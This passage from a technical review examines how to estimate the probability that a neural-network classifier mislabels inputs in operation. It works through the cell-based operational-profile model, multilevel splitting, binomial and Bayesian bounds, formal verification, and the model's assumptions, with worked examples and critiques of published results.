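where X₁ to Xₙ are the data points, K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and h, the bandwidth, is its width. In two dimensions the bumps become small hills. A narrow bandwidth produces a spike at each data point, and a wide one blurs real differences. For the Siemens data, Zhao and colleagues tried several bandwidths, checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and settled on 0.2. That is 50 times the side of a cell, so the estimated profile hardly changes from one cell to the next.

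Each cell has an area of only 0.000016, so its weight is close to the density at its centre multiplied by that area. For example, a cell with a density of 2.5 at its centre has a weight of about 0.00004, which means it receives about one input in 25,000.

The weight also needs a measure of uncertainty, which bootstrapping provides. The program draws a new data set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and fits the density again. After many repetitions, the variance of the fitted densities shows how much the estimate depends on the particular data.

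This step needs no labels, so recordings from ordinary operation are enough. The data must represent actual use, which training data with balanced categories do not.

### Step 3: measuring the error rate within each cell

If a cell contains labelled data, their label becomes the correct label for the whole cell. Occasionally a cell contains data with different labels, because the estimate of r was too high or the data are noisy. Zhao and colleagues then set that cell's error rate to 1, the worst possible value. Many cells may contain no data. For these, the program runs the classifier on random points from the cell and takes the majority answer as correct.

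With the correct label settled, the program draws n random points from the cell, treating all positions in it as equally likely, and counts the wrong answers:

λᵢ ≈ (number of wrong answers) / n

with a variance of λᵢ(1 − λᵢ) / (n − 1). For images, where errors within a region can be extremely rare, the developers use multilevel splitting, the technique that Norden and colleagues applied to simulated driving. Any other method of measuring the error rate in a small region could take its place.

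The majority vote can hide errors. If the classifier mislabels every point in an empty cell, the wrong label wins the vote and counts as correct, so the cell gets an error rate of 0.

### Step 4: combining the estimates

The estimated pmi is the sum of the estimated weights multiplied by the estimated error rates. If E stands for an estimate and V for its variance, the variance of the sum is

V(pmi) = Σ [ E(λᵢ)² · V(Opᵢ) + E(Opᵢ)² · V(λᵢ) + V(λᵢ) · V(Opᵢ) ]

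The first term comes from uncertainty about how often the cell occurs, the second from uncertainty about its error rate, and the third, usually tiny, from both together. The formula holds only if all these estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. If the total follows a normal distribution approximately, the upper confidence bound is

upper bound = E(pmi) + z · √V(pmi)

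where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence and 1.96 for 97.5%.

Suppose in the four-cell example the program tests 1,000 points in each cell, and each weight has a standard error of 10% of its value. The variance is then about 0.00000174 and the standard deviation 0.0013, so the 97.5% upper bound is 0.0118 + 1.96 × 0.0013, or about 0.0144. More than half of the variance comes from the uncertain weight of cell D. Even unlimited testing inside the cells would lower the bound only to 0.0138. To lower it further, the assessor needs better data on how often inputs like those in D occur.

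Cell A adds nothing to this variance because the classifier made no errors in it. But by the rule of three, 1,000 tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.003. Since half of all inputs fall in A, that rate would add 0.0015 to pmi. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty in cells where every test succeeds, which for a good classifier is nearly all of them.

### Results in two dimensions

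Dong and colleagues report results for the Siemens data and for two artificial data sets, one with sparse and one with dense training data. The average cell error is the unweighted average of λᵢ.

| Data | Cells | Test error | Average cell error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

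In the Siemens data, errors cluster along the boundary between the classes, near the middle of the square, where points are also most common. The weights therefore raise the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049. In the sparse data set, points occur almost equally often everywhere, so the weights make little difference. The Siemens calculation takes about 0.04 seconds per cell, or roughly 40 minutes in total.

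The test errors are harder to reconcile with the estimates. If the test points come from the same profile, the test error is also an estimate of pmi, and the two should agree apart from chance. But the test error is 3.7 times the estimate for the Siemens data, almost ten times for the sparse data and 1.5 times for the dense data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell errors to the robustness of the classifiers, but a robust classifier can still be wrong, so this does not explain why two estimates of the same quantity differ. The majority vote is a more likely cause, because in empty cells it in effect checks the classifier's predictions against each other rather than against known labels, and sparse data leave more cells empty.

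The upper bounds are also below the test error. For the Siemens data, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. With that variance, their own formula gives a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance, rather than 1.96 times its square root. The figures listed as variances may actually be standard deviations, in which case the published bound is right. The test error of 0.0180 is well above both bounds.

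### The version for images

Dividing the input space into cells is infeasible for images. A digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even splitting each pixel's brightness into only two ranges would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Nearly all would contain meaningless noise, and no collection of images could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the operational profile in a space with far fewer dimensions. They use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder reduces each image to a few numbers that describe features of the whole image, such as the shape of a digit, instead of single pixels. The decoder rebuilds an approximate image from those numbers. Eight numbers were enough for MNIST and 16 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and kernel density estimation is feasible with so few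 dimensions. The researchers still run the robustness tests on the pixels, because small disturbances occur there.

In the 2021 version, the program divided the compressed space into cells, ranked them by weight and tested only the 170,000 most common for MNIST and the 23,000 most common for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues suggest going down the list until the tested cells cover, say, 99% of use, and assuming an error rate of 1 for the rest. This is cautious, but the untested 1% alone would add 0.01 to pmi, so nobody could use this method to claim a pmi of 0.001.

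Dong and colleagues replaced the ranking with random sampling:

1. Encode every image in the collection and fit a density to the results. The density at image i is its weight wᵢ.
2. Draw k images at random, with repeats allowed.
3. Decode each one into a clean image and test random alterations of it, up to a distance ε that is smaller than r. This gives λᵢ.
4. Take the weighted average.

The last step uses the formulas

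pmi ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V(pmi) = (1 / (k − 1)) · (Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − pmi²)

The variance covers only the randomness from sampling k regions. Dong and colleagues assume that the uncertainty in the weights and error rates is negligible by comparison.

There is a problem with these weights. They would be correct if the k regions were spread evenly over the compressed space. But the regions come from a collection that, by the model's own assumption, already follows the operational profile, so common kinds of image turn up more often in the sample and then receive more weight as well. In the four-cell example, this would multiply each error rate by the square of the cell's share:

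(0.3² × 0.001 + 0.15² × 0.01 + 0.05² × 0.2) / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.0022

The true pmi is 0.0118, more than five times as high. When a collection represents actual use, the plain average over the sampled regions is the right estimate. Zhao and colleagues nearly make this point when they describe such an average over the test set as an oversimplified version of their model that requires the test set to match actual use.

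Very unequal weights also make the variance formula underestimate the variance. If 10 of 1,000 regions have 100 times the weight of the others, the sample is only about as informative as 39 equally weighted regions, but the formula still divides by 999.

### Results on images

Dong and colleagues trained two networks on each collection, one in the ordinary way and one by adversarial training, which replaces the training images with versions altered to mislead the network. They allowed alterations of up to 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a different measure of robustness, the average size of the smallest misleading alteration that a search program called DeepFool could find.

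| Images | Training | Test error | Estimated pmi | Smallest misleading alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.00047 | 0.20 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

By both measures, adversarial training made the networks more robust. But only pmi is a probability that could go into a fault tree, because DeepFool's result does not measure how often a misleading alteration would occur.

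On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated pmi by more than two thirds. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much noise the camera produces. The estimate treats all alterations of up to a tenth of the brightness range per pixel as equally likely, but a good camera produces far less noise than that in daylight. If the real images contain no more noise than the test images, the test error is the better measure of reliability, and the ordinary network is more reliable.

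The MNIST figures are hard to believe as estimates of pmi. A network that mislabels 2.35% of test images is estimated to mislabel only 0.047% of inputs in use, even though those inputs contain added noise. The 2021 version gave 3.65% for a network with the same test error, which is 77 times as high. On CIFAR-10, where the profile is flatter, the two versions gave 23% and 32%. Counting the profile twice would produce this pattern, because double counting has the largest effect when some images are much more common than others. Dong and colleagues note that on MNIST the unweighted average over the regions was far higher than the weighted one, and higher than the test error.

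The choice of images may also have contributed. The regions appear to come from all 70,000 MNIST digits, and the network had trained on 60,000 of them, so it had already seen most of the images around which it was tested. Decoded images lack unusual details, which probably makes them easier to classify.

The calculations are slow but manageable. Testing one region took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, so testing the 25,000 regions used for each CIFAR-10 estimate one after another would take about 47 hours.

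### Two robots and a medical tool

Dong and colleagues simulated an underwater robot that uses a YOLOv3 neural network to recognise six objects: its docking cage, a floating ball, a pipe, an oil barrel and two kinds of gas container. They collected the training images in a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a smaller tank, so that the network could not simply memorise its surroundings. They removed images that showed several objects, reduced each remaining image from 196,608 values to 8, and tested alterations of up to 0.06.

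Adversarial training lowered the robot's estimated pmi, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.917 to 0.854. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. It fell most for the docking cage, from 0.911 to 0.715. The robot has to dock safely at the end of every mission, so a lower pmi averaged over all objects could coincide with a higher risk during docking.

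The second robot was a real one, a small four-wheeled vehicle called Jackal that recognised five traffic signs. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy was worse for this robot. Adversarial training cut the mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801 on test images and to 0.814 on training images. For the one-way sign, average precision fell from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it reduces accuracy too much for the robustness gained.

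For a safety case, they propose counting only the first image in which an object is large enough to recognise. This avoids treating successive views of one object as independent inputs. The resulting pmi describes only the first label for each object, so the software that tracks the object afterwards needs a separate assessment.

The only comparison with an independent calculation used CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. It has 11 inputs and three possible outputs. Dong and colleagues estimated its pmi with their model and with 100,000 plain random samples, and the results agreed. When the allowed alterations were very small, and errors therefore rare, their model found the errors much more easily than random sampling did. This supports the sampling method for a problem with few dimensions, but it is weaker evidence for the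 image version, because CORONET did not need an autoencoder.

### Generalisation times robustness

Both papers sum up the model in a formula:

reliability = generalisability × robustness

Generalisability is how well the classifier handles new inputs drawn from the operational profile, and robustness is how well it copes with small variations of each input. The authors describe each original test image as a seed. The model adds test cases close to it, gives them the seed's label, and weights the results by how often such inputs occur.

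The product is exact in a simple case. Suppose that in each region a classifier either labels the centre correctly and makes occasional errors around it, or gets the whole region wrong. In an invented example, ordinary training leaves 1% of regions entirely wrong and an error rate of 5% in the rest. Reliability is then 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and pmi is 0.0595. If adversarial training reduces the error rate in the good regions to 0.1% but leaves 10% of regions entirely wrong, reliability is 0.90 × 0.999 = 0.8991, and pmi rises to 0.1009. More robust training can therefore produce a less reliable classifier, as Dong and colleagues fear for the ground robot.

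The published results do not fit the formula if generalisability means test accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 83.7% of test images correctly, and its estimated reliability was 90.3%. For the formula to hold, its robustness would have to be 1.08, but robustness is a share of correct answers and cannot exceed 1. The formula is useful as a way of thinking about reliability, which is how Dong and colleagues present it, but a numerical claim requires the sum over cells.

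### What researchers have built on the model since

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) places the cell model among 15 studies that measure how likely random alterations are to mislead a network. Most of them consider one input at a time. For the whole network, the survey defines total statistical robustness as the average of local robustness over the operational profile, and it lists the cell model as one way to estimate this. The definition compares the classifier's label for the altered image with its label for the original. To measure reliability, the assessor must instead compare the altered image's label with the correct one, as the cell model tries to do. Zhao also considers it an open problem to get from such estimates to claims about whole systems.

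In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search a set of plausible noise distributions for the one that causes the most errors, rather than assuming that all alterations within a region are equally likely. Using their method in the weighted sum would make the estimate of each λᵢ more cautious.

The same kind of sum now also appears in work on language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, divide a model's work into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. The chance of success on a random task is

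Σ Wᵢ · Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

where Wᵢ is the share of domain i in a user's tasks, Ωᵢⱼ the share of subdomain j within that domain, and θᵢⱼ the success rate there. Unlike the cell model, this method treats success rates within a domain as related, so results for Python also inform the estimate for C++. The shares can themselves be uncertain. It also estimates the chance of completing a whole series of tasks without failure, which falls quickly as the series grows. A classifier with the pmi of 0.0118 from the four-cell example would have only a 31% chance of labelling 100 independent inputs without an error.

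Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, reports that GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks of the first type for every one of the second would have a success rate of 87.3%, and a user with the opposite mix would have a rate of 58.8%.

Zhao also restates the cell model more generally. One distribution describes how often each demand occurs, and a second describes the forms that a demand takes, such as different wordings of a request or slightly different images of the same sign. The form can matter a great deal. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of the prompt altered a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. But if the test data already contain the natural variation, adding it through robustness tests counts it twice. This also applies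 to the image version of the cell model, because photographs taken during operation already include camera noise, so testing further random noise around each one can make the estimated pmi too high. Zhao offers the general scheme as a research programme and says that nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

Herd and colleagues use a similar sum for road images, but they divide the inputs into much larger units. Three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, strong or light wind, and day or night, give only eight situations. A tester can collect labelled images in each, so the method doesn't have to assume that all images in a situation share a label or guess about empty cells. It does assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation, which is more doubtful for "rain at night" than for a tiny region around one image.

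Robustness results can also serve as a starting point instead of a final estimate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) includes robustness analyses among the evidence an assessor can use to form an initial belief about a classifier before any operational data are available. Zhao and colleagues (2021) likewise described their model partly as a source of the prior knowledge that Bayesian assessments of self-driving cars need, and that earlier work had assumed was available.

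## How is the chance of error within a small region measured?

For each small region, or cell, the weighted sum uses the chance λ that a random input from that region gets the wrong label. Most robustness research instead examines whether the region contains any misclassified input.

### Whether errors exist and how common they are

Zhao lists three worst-case questions: whether any alteration within a set distance changes the label, what the largest distance is at which none does, and which alteration misleads the network most. Attack programs search for such alterations, and formal verification tries to prove that none exist. Probabilistic robustness is instead the share of random alterations that leave the label unchanged.

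Suppose the classifier mislabels one in a trillion altered inputs in one region and one in five in another. Both regions fail a worst-case test because both contain errors, but the first adds practically nothing to pmi, while the second adds a fifth of its weight. A worst-case result gives a value for λ only when it proves that every input in the region gets the correct label, in which case λ is 0.

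The worst case matters when an attacker is looking for the one alteration that causes an error. Camera noise is not chosen to cause errors, so Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety.

Some researchers turn the share back into a pass or fail result by setting a tolerance for it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites tolerances from 1% to 50%. Even a classifier that passed at 1% in every region could have a pmi as high as 0.01, so an assessor needs the share itself.

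Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, but to find how far an image can be altered without changing its label, rather than to measure this share. It classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label. If noise of strength σ leaves that label in place with probability p, no alteration smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) shapes the noise to match the differences among 500 similar images, so that it resembles natural variation. At a noise setting of 0.5, this method certified the correct answer to "is this person smiling?" for 92% of 100 test faces, against 45% with ordinary noise. The same setting does not mean equally strong noise in the two cases, so the gap is hard to interpret.

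Niazi and colleagues use 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. Even 100 identical labels would show only that p is above 0.933, so the underlying network may still mislabel up to 6.7% of such copies. The guarantee covers the majority vote, so a car would benefit only if it took that vote on every image.

### The cost of simple random sampling

Counting wrong labels among random points, as in the Siemens example, is slow when errors are rare. By the formula for plain random simulation, estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ with a relative error of 10% takes about 10¹² points.

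In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran five million samples through an image classifier with two million parameters in about an hour. At that speed, running 10¹² samples from a region around a single image would take 23 years.

### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Webb and colleagues avoided this problem with an adaptive form of multilevel splitting, which Norden and colleagues later applied to simulated driving. The technique grew out of a 1951 method for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that it is also called subset simulation.

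The method needs a score for how close each point is to an error:

s(x) = (network's highest output for any wrong label) − (its output for the right label)

The score is negative while the right label ranks highest and reaches 0 when a wrong label ties with it. Webb and colleagues treat the network's own label for the unaltered image as the right one. For a reliability estimate, the right label has to be the ground truth, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses to define an error.

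The program then works as follows, with the settings that Webb and colleagues chose for small networks:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the region and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the highest-scoring tenth of the points reach. If it would be above 0, use 0 instead.
3. Discard the points below the threshold and copy the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or falls below the threshold. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. It spreads the copies over the part of the region above the threshold.
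5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches 0, then count the share of points that are errors.

The estimate is the product of the shares:

λ ≈ P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last threshold below 0)

If four rounds each keep a tenth of the points and 40% of the points in the fifth round are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.4 = 0.00004. Ten rounds at one tenth each bring the estimate down to 10⁻¹⁰.

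Those ten rounds take about 10,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 10⁸ runs of the network, a ten-thousandth of what simple sampling needs. The precision would be similar if the points in each round were independent. Each share would then have a relative variance of 0.9 / (0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009, and the ten variances would add up to 0.009, which gives a relative error of about 9.5%.

### How well it works

Webb and colleagues first tried multilevel splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 statements about this network, 172 could be violated and 328 could not. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172. Simple sampling with 10¹⁰ points missed eight of them and took about three minutes per statement, compared with three seconds for multilevel splitting. Neither method reported a violation of the other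 328.

On the classifier with two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with simple sampling where errors were common enough to compare. But memory limited the program to 300 points at a time, so by the same calculation as above, the relative error of an estimate would be at least about 55% for an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

The method can also show effects that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as its developers' training method made it robust to alterations of up to 0.1 of the brightness range. The share of errors among alterations of up to 0.2 also fell, but among alterations of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

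Later researchers have mostly tried to make the measurement faster. Webb and colleagues suggested guiding the random steps with the network's gradients, which show the direction in which the score rises fastest. Zhao's survey lists a 2023 method that does this. In early 2025 Zhao found no standard benchmark for comparing estimates of probabilistic robustness, but *PRBench* (2025) has since introduced one.

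### Where multilevel splitting goes wrong

The estimate is unbiased if the program samples perfectly above each threshold and the scores vary continuously. In practice, the Markov chains take a limited number of steps, so the copies stay too close to the points they came from. CIFAR-10 photographs have about four times as many input values as MNIST digits and needed more steps for the same accuracy. Keeping a quarter or half of the points each round, instead of a tenth, should reduce random variation, but in the experiments it biased the estimates for rare errors.

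As in simulated driving, the method fails if no near misses lead towards the errors. Suppose the errors fill a pocket that takes up one millionth of the region, and the scores just outside it are low. The first 10,000 points have only a 1% chance of hitting the pocket, and later rounds will probably move away from it. There is a 74% chance that none of 30 runs finds it. All the runs could then give similar estimates that are too low, so the very small spread between runs that Webb and colleagues report does not prove that their estimates are accurate. They could check their estimates against simple sampling only where errors were not too rare.

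If a region contains no errors, the threshold may never reach 0, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. This zero does not prove that the region is free of errors. Without assumptions about the Markov chains, the only evidence is that the first 10,000 independent points contained no error, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0003 on the chance of error.

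A reliability estimate rarely needs λ to ten decimal places. If the target for pmi is 0.0001, an error rate of one in a million within a region is negligible. Simple sampling can show that λ is below 0.00001 with about 300,000 error-free points, which takes the large classifier under four minutes. Multilevel splitting is more useful for comparing very robust networks.

### What it means to find no errors

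A good classifier makes no errors in most regions, however the program samples them. The variance formula that Dong and colleagues use then gives zero, as it did for cell A in the four-cell example. The upper confidence bound for λ is also zero, so ten points without an error appear to be as strong evidence as ten million.

The rule of three gives a proper 95% bound of about 3/n. When n is small, the exact value, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), should be used instead. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same argument to estimate how far a network's outputs may go beyond the sampled ones. According to the paper, its limit on the outputs may be too loose to be useful when the network has many inputs, but the 3/n bound on the share of errors does not depend on the number of inputs.

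The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the binomial bound to samples that contain errors. Its upper end is the error rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors equals a small threshold chosen in advance. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses these intervals for all its robustness bounds.

The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior for λ. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior after k errors in n tests is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its mean is (k + 1) / (n + 2), and its variance is never zero.

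| Points tested, no errors | Bound from the usual variance | 95% binomial bound | Mean of the Beta posterior | 95% bound from the Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.259 | 0.083 | 0.238 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0295 | 0.0098 | 0.0292 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

This prior becomes far too pessimistic when there are many regions, because it sets the expected error rate in each region to one half before testing. If 1,000 points were tested in each of the 62,500 cells of the Siemens example, the combined estimate of pmi would still be 0.001 even if none of the 62.5 million tests found an error.

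A joint binomial bound avoids this. With n points in every cell and no errors in any of them, the sum of all the λᵢ is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. In the worst case, all of this error probability is in the cell with the largest weight, so pmi is at most 3/n times that weight. If the four-cell example had produced no errors in 1,000 points per cell, the bound would be 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015. The bound becomes extremely low with thousands of small cells, but it is only as reliable as the cells' labels and weights.

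### What a proof for part of a region adds

Formal verification can prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a region, including untested points. The simplest technique is interval arithmetic. For example, if inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. The program computes such ranges for each layer of the network in turn. The proof is complete if the correct label's score minus each other label's score has a lower bound above zero.

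The ranges are often too wide because the technique ignores connections between values. For example, if a is between 0 and 1, the technique gives a range of −1 to 1 for a − a, which is always 0. A failed proof therefore does not mean the region contains errors. But the calculation is fast. A program in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes about 0.02 milliseconds per image for smaller networks on a graphics processor.

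A fault in the verification program could invalidate a proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) therefore presents a certifier that is itself proved correct. The certifier first computes limits on how quickly the network's outputs can change, then checks each output in about 8 milliseconds.

If a proof covers a share v of the region, errors can occur only in the rest, so λ is at most 1 − v. Dong and colleagues suggest setting λ to v, which is a mistake. Sampling the rest lowers the bound further. If 90% of a region is proved and 3,000 points sampled from the remaining 10% contain no errors, the bound is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Reaching the same bound without the proof would take 30,000 points.

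For images, though, a proof has to cover the whole cell to be of much use. Suppose it covers only a box whose sides are 99% as long as the cell's. With two inputs, the box fills 0.99², or 98%, of the cell's area. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it fills 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or 0.04%, of the volume. If all points in the cell are equally likely, this is also the chance that an input from the cell falls inside the box.

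### Bounds that hold with certainty

Since 2024, several research groups have combined proofs with probabilities. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) describe a program that starts with one box containing all possible inputs. If it cannot prove the box safe or unsafe, it splits the box and tries again on the parts. The probabilities of the boxes proved safe add up to a lower bound on the chance of a correct output. Subtracting the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe from 1 gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold with certainty for the assumed distribution of inputs, whereas sampling gives a bound that holds only at a stated confidence.

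Boetius and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their program took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier one took 33 minutes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use random samples to decide where to split, so that large boxes fall entirely on one side of the boundary between safe and unsafe.

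*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem by whether individual neurons are active instead of splitting the inputs, which works better for images. It checks only whether the probability that the network keeps its label under slight random noise is at least 95%, with a limit of two minutes per image. Because it calculates the probabilities by sampling, its answers are not quite certain, but the confidence is nearly always above 99.99%.

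| Source | Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 5 inputs, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided | 47 to 386 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | rocket landing controller, 9 inputs, 5 layers of 20 neurons | 8% to 65% undecided | 13 to 34 seconds |
| Wang and Tsiotras | MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | answer for 57% of images | 65 seconds on average |
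| Wang and Tsiotras | CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | answer for all images | 7 seconds on average |
| Wang and Tsiotras | CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | answer for 33% of images | 85 seconds on average |

These guarantees are still too loose for most reliability claims. In their best result for an ACAS Xu network, Li and colleagues prove that the failure probability is at most 1.5%. Testing about 200 random points without finding a failure would support the same limit at 95% confidence, and would take a fraction of a second. A 95% threshold also allows an error rate of 0.05 in every region. That would satisfy Pai's requirement of at most 0.1 misses per image, but it is 50 times too high for a pmi of 0.001.

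### Changes in lighting and blur

All these methods need a probability distribution over possible alterations to the image, and the result depends on which distribution is chosen, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) points out. Independent noise in every pixel is convenient, but it doesn't represent what happens on the road, where the light changes, the lens gets dirty and the car shakes.

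*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on large general-purpose image models. Blur like that of frosted glass reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by 9.4%, and a frost effect reduced accuracy on pictures of food by 3.3%. These are average losses under conditions the researchers chose. An assessor would also need to know how often a camera's images are that blurred to convert these losses into error rates in use.

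Natural changes can be easier to test than pixel noise, because a few numbers describe them. An assessor might record how brightness and blur vary in images from a car's camera, draw 3,000 pairs of values from those records and apply each pair to one image of a sign. If the classifier makes no errors, its error rate for that image under those changes is below 0.001 at 95% confidence.

Formal proofs also become more practical when only brightness varies. Brightening an image multiplies every pixel by the same number, so engineers can add this step to the front of the network and treat brightness as its only input. A proof can then cover 99% of the brightness range instead of a negligible part of the region. The proof applies only to changes in brightness, so a sign that is both dark and blurred needs a separate test.

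## Which assumptions does the combined estimate rest on, and do they hold?

The weighted sum over cells is exact, but an assessor can obtain its weights and error rates only by making assumptions, of which Dong and colleagues list seven. Siemens Mobility's *AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge*, the brief for Dong and colleagues' two-dimensional example, requires an argument for every assumption, based on grounds such as plausibility, physical properties or statistical tests. It also suggests that a misclassification probability of 0.001 or lower could be enough for safety-related uses, and that safety-critical uses need much lower probabilities.

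### The distance between classes

The method assumes that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2r apart and that the data reveal this distance. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) provided the main evidence in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image in four collections, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label, using the same measure of distance as Dong and colleagues. The collections included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of ImageNet's categories.

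| Images | Smallest distance between training images with different labels (2r) | r | Alteration that researchers usually test | r as a multiple of that alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

In every collection, the test images lay slightly further than this distance from any training image with a different label. In the first three collections, 2r is about three to seven times the usual alteration. Dong and colleagues give r, rather than 2r, as three to seven times the alteration, which doubles the apparent margin, but the values of r in their experiments match the table.

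The results also depend on deleting a few images. SVHN contained a duplicate image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image, and the distance of 0.094 holds only after removing three of the 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two other very noisy images. If duplicates with conflicting labels are left in, the smallest distance is zero and no cell is small enough. Because r depends on the single closest pair, one wrong label among tens of thousands can ruin the estimate. An assessor may delete such a pair, but should first show that a label was wrong rather than the image ambiguous.

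Conflicts are more common outside image collections. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied the same measurement to 13 data sets and found that eight were separated. In the other five, some examples had very similar features but different labels, and separating the classes required removing 3% to 32% of the examples. This matters for tools such as CORONET, because two patients with the same 11 values may need different decisions.

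Images from different classes can also be close together. Suppose that in fog the digits on a distant sign are only 5% darker than their background. Apart from camera noise, pictures of a 30 sign and an 80 sign taken from the same spot then differ by at most 0.05 in any pixel, so r is at most 0.025. Benchmarks rarely contain such pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured existing collections rather than all possible images, and warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

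Collecting more data doesn't necessarily settle the value of r. If two classes in a square meet along a line without a gap, eight times as many points cut the distance between the closest points of different classes to about a quarter, and the distance keeps shrinking as more points are added. In Dong and colleagues' two artificial data sets, r was 0.0044 for the sparse one and 0.0020 for the dense one.

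Dong and colleagues reply that a stable r should exist for any real problem whose inputs have a physical meaning, and that a small r indicates a hard problem. They suggest updating r as new labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells when r changes significantly. This is sensible, but it corrects the cells only after a conflicting pair has appeared.

### Data that represent use

The weights are correct only if the data follow the operational profile, and balanced training data do not. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and propose reweighting the data, adding simulated or generated images, or adapting records from similar products with experts' help. They consider the task manageable because it needs no manual labels.

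Reweighting works only for conditions that the data contain. If the data include no images recorded at night, no weight can make up for their absence, and the realism of generated night images is limited by the program that produced them.

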